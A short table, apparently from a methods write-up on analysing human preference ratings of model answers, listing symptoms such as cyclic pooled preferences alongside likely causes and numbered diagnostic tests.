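| Pooled preferences form a cycle | Raters rank the answers differently | Refit within rater groups (Test 1), or have each rater judge all three pairs |
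| A component replicates only when the mix of prompts stays the same | Pooling | Change the mix (Test 5) |
| A component of the answers replicates but doesn't improve predictions | Answers vary in a way that raters ignore | Predict held-out choices with the context included (Test 6) |
| Compliance and quality follow two separate curves | A conditioning variable | Label the prompts without seeing the ratings, then refit (Test 1) |
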